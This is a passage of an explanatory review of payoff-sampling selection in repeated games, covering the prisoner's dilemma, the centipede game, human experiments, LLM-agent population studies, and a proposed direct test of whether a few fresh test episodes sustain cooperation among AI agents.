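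Now let the developer test tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect in one fresh episode each, with R above 1 + g. The two reciprocators cooperate with each other throughout. If p is their combined share, one of them wins unless both meet defectors, so

w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

This is above p in every mixed market, so the population moves to full cooperation. Reciprocators go from 1% to 99% of the market in about nine rounds of replacement. Two copies of tit-for-tat would have the same effect. Adding more copies of always-defect would not slow the move to cooperation, because none of them can beat a reciprocator that has met another reciprocator.

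Izquierdo and Izquierdo describe this kind of outcome in general in their work on strategy sets closed under payoff sampling. A set of strategies is closed if, when all opponents use strategies in it, the test always selects a strategy in it. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger form a closed set here, because a reciprocator earns R per episode against either of them and a defector earns 1 + g.

If the candidates included an agent that cooperates unconditionally, the set would no longer be closed. This agent earns R against a reciprocator, as much as another reciprocator would, so it wins some of the ties. Once it is in the market, a defector that meets it earns R(1 + g), more than any other candidate can.

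Suppose the developer tests one reciprocator, one unconditional cooperator and one defector once each. Let c be the unconditional cooperators' share and d the defectors'. The defector wins if it meets an unconditional cooperator. It also wins if it meets any other type and the other two candidates both meet defectors. Its chance of selection is therefore c + (1 − c)d². The other two candidates are equally likely to win, so their shares become equal and c = (1 − d)/2. Setting the defector's chance equal to d gives d = √2 − 1. The market settles at about 41% defectors and 29% each of the other two types, however long the episode is.

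Sethi's *Stable Sampling in Repeated Games* (2021) applies payoff sampling to finitely repeated games. Izquierdo and Izquierdo describe it as a study of equilibria in symmetric games of this kind, with several applications. It considers tie-breaking rules that give every top-scoring strategy some chance of selection. These rules matter more in repeated games than in one-shot games, because different strategies often produce the same moves and so tie.

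### Defecting in the last round

Universal reciprocity is stable in these examples partly because the developer has left out an obvious candidate, the late defector, which reciprocates until the final round and then defects. A late defector earns R + g against a reciprocator and R − 1 against another late defector. A reciprocator earns R against another reciprocator and R − 1 − l against a late defector. Subtracting R − 1 from all four payoffs gives the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

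Suppose the developer tests always-defect, the late defector and the reciprocator in one ten-round episode each. Always-defect wins only if the other two are both matched with it in their tests. This happens with probability d², where d is its share of the market, so it disappears. The other two policies then face a one-shot dilemma with one trial each, and the reciprocator slowly disappears too. In the end, every policy cooperates for nine of the ten rounds. With two episodes per candidate and the textbook payoffs, 26% of policies would also cooperate in the tenth round.

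The developer could then add a policy that defects from the ninth round, which does better against late defectors than they do against each other. Very thorough testing would favour each earlier defector in turn, by the same backward reasoning that leads to defection in every round in Nash equilibrium.

Ending episodes at random prevents policies from planning for the last round, but it makes test results depend partly on how long an episode happens to last. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, and a developer gives one reciprocator and one always-defector one episode each. When both meet reciprocators, the reciprocator wins if its episode lasts at least three rounds, ties if it lasts two, and loses if it lasts one. With the textbook payoffs, w(p) = p − 0.145p², which is less than p, so reciprocators slowly disappear. If the developer also tests a second reciprocating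 candidate, the market instead settles at about 97% reciprocators. The developer could also fix the length without telling the agents, although a policy trained on many such episodes might learn when they end.

### The centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop the game or continue it, and there is a strategy for every stopping point. A player who continues lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. With four turns, each player has three strategies, and the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

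| | Second player stops at first chance | Second player stops at second chance | Second player never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First player stops at second chance | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First player never stops | −1, 3 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

Sandholm and colleagues study two large populations, one for each role, in which players test all their strategies. When strategies tie, players choose the one that stops earliest, which is the tie-breaking rule least favourable to cooperation.

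With one trial of each strategy, immediate stopping (the Nash outcome) is globally stable if the game has only two turns. In any longer game, the population moves away from it as soon as a few players cooperate. In the four-turn game, suppose a small share ε of each population uses each of the two more cooperative strategies. A second player's trial of "never stop" can beat the player's other trials if it meets either kind of cooperative opponent and those other trials go badly enough. The probability of this is about 2ε, but only a share ε of second players currently use the strategy, so that share grows.

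The population then settles close to full cooperation. In the six-turn game, 24% of the players who move last never stop, 42% stop only at their final turn and 34% stop at their second-to-last. These shares barely change as the game gets longer. Sandholm and colleagues prove that this mix is locally stable in games of three to six turns. For games of up to 20 turns, their numerical checks indicate that the population reaches such a mix from every starting point except the one where everyone stops immediately. With one trial, these results depend only on the order of the payoffs, so they hold whenever continuing lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by more than 2.

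With more trials, the threshold has the same form as in the R-round dilemma. In the four-turn game, a first player who never stops earns 4 from an opponent who never stops and loses 1 to each opponent who stops immediately. If one of k trials is against an opponent who never stops and the rest are against opponents who stop immediately, the total is 4 − (k − 1), which is positive for up to four trials. In general, immediate stopping is unstable if the number of trials is at most the number of turns, or at most one fewer when the number of turns is odd.

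Above that threshold, immediate stopping is stable only against very small changes in the mix of strategies. For the four-turn game with up to 100 trials, Sandholm and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 possible mixes lead to it. If everyone is stopping immediately, it takes only 0.2% of the players who move first changing strategy to upset that outcome.

With 32 trials of each strategy, 79% of first players still continue at their first turn. Second players who never stop average 2.00 per game, and those who stop at their second chance average 2.21, but never stopping scores higher by luck in about 28% of such comparisons. Thorough testing is less effective here than in the one-shot dilemma, where the defector's average lead never falls below the smaller of g and l. As more first players stop immediately, the second player's choice matters in fewer games, so the differences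 in average score between second-player strategies shrink and become harder to detect.

With still more trials, the population cycles instead of settling. The share of first players who continue at their first turn varies between 50% and 83% with 50 trials, between 28% and 70% with 100, and between 16% and 45% with 200. Sandholm and colleagues calculated these cycles numerically only for the four-turn game, so the results do not show how many trials it would take to reduce cooperation in a longer game.

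A developer would rarely test a separate agent for every stopping point. In a related computer model by Izquierdo and Izquierdo, each player instead tests only its current strategy and one other, which is called the test-two rule. Cooperation was again high when players tried each strategy once, and more trials led to cycles that were mostly cooperative.

Action sampling is harder to apply to long episodes. Sandholm and colleagues point out that one play of a long game usually reveals only part of the opponent's strategy. A furniture agent that deals openly for ten weeks cannot tell whether the buyer was using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation.

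### Rounds are not extra trials

A ten-round episode produces ten scores but only one draw of an opponent. Suppose the furniture company can run 20 rounds per candidate and is choosing between a reciprocator and an always-defector. If it runs two ten-round episodes for each, reciprocators take over the market. If it runs 20 one-round episodes, each with a new opponent, the reciprocator never gets to respond to anyone and behaves like an ordinary cooperator, so defection takes over. Both tests use 20 rounds per candidate, but k, the number of episodes, is 2 in the first and 20 in the second.

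Treating rounds as independent trials also makes a result look more certain than it is. A reciprocator that meets another reciprocator scores 1 in all ten rounds, so a developer who looked only at the spread of those scores would think the average was exact. But if the next opponent always defects, the reciprocator averages −0.05 per round. In a market split evenly between reciprocators and defectors, its average from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and adding rounds hardly changes that. Longer episodes average out scoring errors that vary from round to round, but reducing the variation due to which opponent is drawn requires more episodes.

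## What have experiments with people and with AI agents found?

### People in the one-shot dilemma

In 2018 Friederike Mengel compared 29 laboratory sessions from 16 papers in which people played the prisoner's dilemma once with each stranger they met. Arigapudi and colleagues report that people cooperated 37% of the time on average. Cooperation was lower where l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, was higher, but it did not depend on g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator.

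The sampling model predicts a similar pattern. With two or three trials of each action, cooperation settles between 24% and 33% if l is small enough and disappears if l is larger, while g hardly matters. Arigapudi and colleagues think two or three trials are realistic for a laboratory session, because longer tests would cost subjects money and take effort. They conclude that the model fits the data quite well.

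The fit is worse than it looks from the averages. The median l was 1, so at least half the sessions had an l of 1 or more. If everyone tried each action twice and broke ties with a coin flip, those sessions should have ended with no cooperation. The others should have reached 28% at most, so the overall average should have been 14% or less. With three trials of each action, it should have been at most about 17%. People cooperated more than twice as often as that, so sampling alone can't explain the level of cooperation, though it may help explain how cooperation varies with l and g.

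Two other kinds of model can produce 37%. In a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, and they make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. If g and l are both 1, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, and the standard version of the model gives a cooperation rate of

1/(1 + e^λ),

where λ measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. Setting λ to 0.53 gives 37%, but other values would give any rate between 0 and 50%. This model also predicts that cooperation falls as g rises, which Mengel's data do not show.

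The other models assume that people care about fairness or want to repay kindness. A higher g makes defecting more tempting without benefiting a cooperative opponent, so cooperation should fall in these models too. A higher l could lower or raise cooperation. It increases the loss from cooperating with a defector, but it also means that defecting does more harm to someone who cooperates.

An advantage of the sampling model is that it has no free parameters once k is fixed. But most people in these experiments could see the payoffs, so they didn't need to discover them by trial. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that "black box" experiments, in which players see only what they earned, would suit the model better.

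### People in other games

In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura tested payoff sampling on two-player, two-action games that groups of people played for 200 periods. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) reports that payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and a model based on regret-like impulses all predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium did.

In 2011, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree corrected errors in some of the original calculations and found that the four alternatives performed about equally well, while Nash equilibrium was still clearly last. After the corrections, action sampling fitted best with samples of 12 observations, far more than the two or three that sustain cooperation in the dilemma. The results support sampling as a rough account of how people choose, but they provide little evidence about whether it sustains cooperation, because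 neither action was dominant in these games.

A 2015 study by Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi is closer to the question because it concerns dominated actions. They applied the one-trial model to experiments in which groups harvested a shared resource. The model reproduced the persistent use of dominated actions and the wide spread of choices. Quantal response could do the same only if the researchers chose a different error rate for each game.

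### Learning agents with random or similar partners

Researchers have also run selection on AI agents that earn their scores by playing each other. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, an early example from DeepMind, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 50 agents and drew five for each episode. The two games were Cleanup, in which apples grow only if some players do unrewarded cleaning, and Harvest, in which apples stop growing if the players pick them too fast.

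Each agent could have an inner reward, added to its own score during training, that depended on how well the other players were doing. Selection acted on the settings of this reward. When agents met at random, the group's total score in Cleanup stayed near zero, as it did without an inner reward. When the researchers grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, scores became very high. Grouping did not help agents that had no inner reward.

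A third arrangement kept random groups but gave all five players the same inner reward, which the researchers selected based on the group's total score. It worked as well as grouping players by cooperativeness.

The luck of which partners an agent drew had little influence on these results, because each agent's fitness was a moving average over many episodes. The newest episode counted for 0.1%, so the latest 1,000 episodes made up only 63% of the average. Agents also had to play four million steps, or 4,000 episodes, before selection could apply to them. Theory predicts that cooperation will fail under random matching when tests are long, as it did here, but nobody ran the same population with short tests.

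### Passing on advice between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied selection among language models in a donor game. In each round, a donor decides how much of its resources to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round and some earlier donations by others.

Each generation had 12 agents, all using the same language model. They played the 12-round game twice, and the six with the most resources survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each model.

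Average resources rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cooperation developed in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to develop. Repeated games can have such thresholds, but five runs are too few to locate one.

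It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If models tend to rewrite strategies in one direction, behaviour can drift that way even when survival is random.

### Strategies that play every rival

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned these into programs. For each combination of model and prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. A population of 12 players then went through a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

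1. Every player meets each of the other 11 in a match of 1,000 rounds, using a strategy drawn at random from its type.
2. The process copies one player, with a chance proportional to its total score.
3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.
4. This repeats until only one type is left.

If scores made no difference, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the players. Aggressive players would take over in 33% of runs that start with four players of each type, and in 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive players out of 12. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the share of runs with the basic prompt that ended with only aggressive players. "Noise" means each action had a 10% chance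 of being reversed.

| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if scores made no difference | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |

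When all types of strategy started in equal numbers, selection worked against aggression, mainly because cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other for almost all of the 1,000 rounds. Noise removed most of their advantage for the newer models. Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its own strategies raised the share of runs won by aggressive players from 12% to 59% when those players started in the majority.

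The payoffs explain why ChatGPT-4o's aggressive majority won about as often as its starting numbers would predict. These are the average scores per round.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, an aggressive player meets seven others of its own type and averages 1.94. A cooperative player meets all eight aggressive players but gains more from the other three, and also averages 1.94. Selection therefore started with almost no difference between the averages of these two types.

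Every player in these experiments faced the whole population, so its score did not depend on which opponents it happened to draw. Chance still affected which strategies the players drew and which player the process copied. Neither study varied the number of matches.

### Matches that are almost one-shot

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments that were closer to the one-shot dilemma. Each had 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player played against the other 23, and the number of copies of each strategy then changed in proportion to the square of its relative average score. Each tournament lasted five phases, and the researchers ran each condition once.

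The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When it was 75%, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average. At that setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7%. GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. By the fifth, the population consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

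With a 25% chance of ending, the same line-up did not change over the five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but rounding may also explain it. A strategy with two copies needed a count of about 2.5 before rounding to gain a third. Because the rule squared relative scores, the strategy had to score about 12% above the average to reach that count, and a smaller advantage added no copies.

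The near-one-shot result is consistent with the sampling model, which predicts that defection takes over with the textbook payoffs and four or more trials. But copying and ordinary selection on average scores predict the same result, so a test with 23 opponents per player can't distinguish between these explanations. A run with two opponents per player would have been more informative.

### Hundreds of agents in small and large groups

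One study did vary the number of encounters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user could choose one of three language models and tell it to be collective or selfish. The assistants played 20-round games in randomly drawn groups of 4 or 64, using strategies the models had written in advance.

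After four games, each user looked at one other user and might copy their choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying rose with the difference in their scores. A small share of choices also changed at random. The researchers did 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, then repeated the experiment with 16 games before each round of copying. The table shows the average share of collective assistants in the last 100 generations.

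| Game | Group size | 4 games before copying | 16 games before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 19% |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 54% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 10% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 9% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 20% |

The results depended heavily on group size and hardly at all on the number of games. In the public goods game, groups of 64 achieved only 4% of the possible gain in total payoffs, compared with 65% for groups of four. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective assistants, which then do well enough to be worth copying.

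The last two columns are consistent with the sampling model. Scores in this experiment ran from 0 to 1, and the chance of copying another user was 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in scores. The chance could therefore only vary between 27% and 73%, and over that range the formula is close to a straight line, so good and bad luck roughly cancel. Theory therefore predicts that four games and 16 games will give about the same result, as they did.

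The researchers also tried a formula four times as sensitive to scores, which generally left fewer collective assistants. They varied this sensitivity and the number of games separately, so they did not test whether the number of games matters when selection is strong. Even in a combined test, users would be copying each other, so rare collective assistants would seldom be tried.

Population size can matter as well as group size. In Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game, adding one or two agents to a population of six stopped selection from favouring the lowest contributor when the risk was moderate or high. That result did not hold when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the competing models.

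### Experiments that calculate selection from average scores

Several studies had language models play each other, then calculated which types would spread. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) did this for three types of agent based on Kimi-K2, starting from equal numbers of each. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* used average scores from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that letting agents communicate changed which types survived.

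Both studies used the replicator dynamics, which depend only on average scores and so leave out the luck of individual tests. The second study resampled its games 2,000 times, but only to check how reliable its averages were. A researcher could use the same data for a sampling calculation by drawing k games for each type and selecting the type with the higher total, instead of averaging all the games.

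*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) simulated imitation directly. Its agents split restaurant bills, so ordering an expensive meal raised everyone's costs, and under some strategies agents punished those who did. Heavier punishment led the whole population to cooperate. The language model carried out its assigned strategy correctly every time, so the result depends more on the strategies and the rule for copying them than on the model's inclinations.

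### What the experiments leave untested

The sampling prediction assumes that each developer tests both kinds of policy, draws separate opponents for each from the policies in use, and deploys whichever scored higher. A test of the prediction would have to meet these conditions and vary the number of episodes. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Who meets whom | Encounters before selection | Number of encounters varied? | Both kinds always tested? |
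|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 of 50 agents, at random or by cooperativeness | Thousands of episodes | No | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Pairs from a group of 12 | 24 | No | No |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Every pair among 12 | 11 | No | No |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Every pair among 12 | 11 | No | No |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Every pair among 24 | 23 | No | No |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Random groups of 4 or 64 among 512 | 4 or 16 | Yes | No |

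The 2026 experiment by Willis and colleagues comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It had 512 users in groups of four, so any two users being compared had usually met different opponents, and their draws were nearly fresh. But no experiment in the table meets all three conditions, so whether a few fresh episodes sustain cooperation among AI agents is untested.

### A direct test

The simplest direct test would use a market of 1,000 policies that play the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One policy deals openly and the other bluffs. The market starts with 10% open policies, and the researcher repeats these steps:

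1. Pick a policy at random to retire.
2. Test one open and one bluffing candidate in k episodes each, drawing a new opponent from the market for every episode.
3. Put the candidate with the higher total in the empty place, and flip a coin if they tie.

Twenty thousand replacements would equal 20 rounds of the whole market and, with two episodes per candidate, would require 80,000 short games. By then, the share of open policies should be about 3% with one episode per candidate, 26% with two, 13% with three and close to zero with four. In a market of this size, chance would typically move the 26% figure by less than two percentage points, so a few runs could distinguish these outcomes.

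The researcher would first have to check that the policies behave as intended. Language models don't always follow a simple rule, and even rare slips would change the predictions. Suppose the open policy cooperates 95.7% of the time and the bluffing policy 2.2%, as GPT-4o mini and Gemini did in the near-one-shot tournament. The next table shows where the market would settle if the slips were independent of each other.

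| Fresh episodes per candidate | Policies that never slip | Policies that slip at these rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% |
| 4 | 0% | 4% |

With one episode each, open policies disappear so slowly that a few accidental wins can sustain them. A researcher who ran only that condition might wrongly conclude that the theory had failed. The peak at two episodes is a better sign that lucky draws of opponents keep open policies in the market. Large random errors in the scores would also keep some there, but their share would fall steadily as the number of episodes rose.

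Changing the payoffs would provide a second check. With two episodes per candidate, cutting the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to −2 raises l from 0.5 to 1.5, and open policies should disappear. Raising the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 9 should barely reduce the share of open policies, to between 24% and 25%. Models in which agents make more mistakes when those mistakes lower their payoffs less would not predict this difference.

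Two further versions would show which part of the procedure matters. In one, both candidates face the same opponents. In the other, the developer compares two policies already in use and copies the better one. Open policies should die out in both versions, even with two episodes per candidate.

A simpler first step would be to reuse the strategies that Willis and colleagues published in 2025. The researcher could use only ChatGPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative strategies and assume that every match gives the average score for its pairing. In tests of two to five fresh matches, a cooperative candidate that meets at least one cooperative opponent would then outscore an aggressive candidate that meets none. Cooperation should therefore spread even if very few players cooperate at first. With very long tests, it should spread only if cooperative players already make up more than 22% of the population.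 If they start at 10%, cooperation should therefore spread with tests of two matches and decline with tests of several hundred. Individual strategies differ from the averages, so the researcher would need to calculate the exact predictions from the full set of matches.

Later experiments could let a language model write new policies during the run, as developers do. They would then need a control in which agents are removed and copied at random, like the one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions, and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. When mistakes were expensive, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. Accuracy also rose in the random control, from 38% to 67%. With ten runs per condition, the rise in the control could have been chance,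 or the model may tend to write more careful prompts each time.

The same could happen with bargaining agents. If a model tends to make prompts more polite when rewriting them, open dealing could spread without winning any tests. A researcher could measure that tendency by replacing agents at random in some runs. The researcher should also treat each run as a single result, because agents within a run share ancestors. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalized agents for the length of their answers, the final population descended from one original agent in eight of ten runs.
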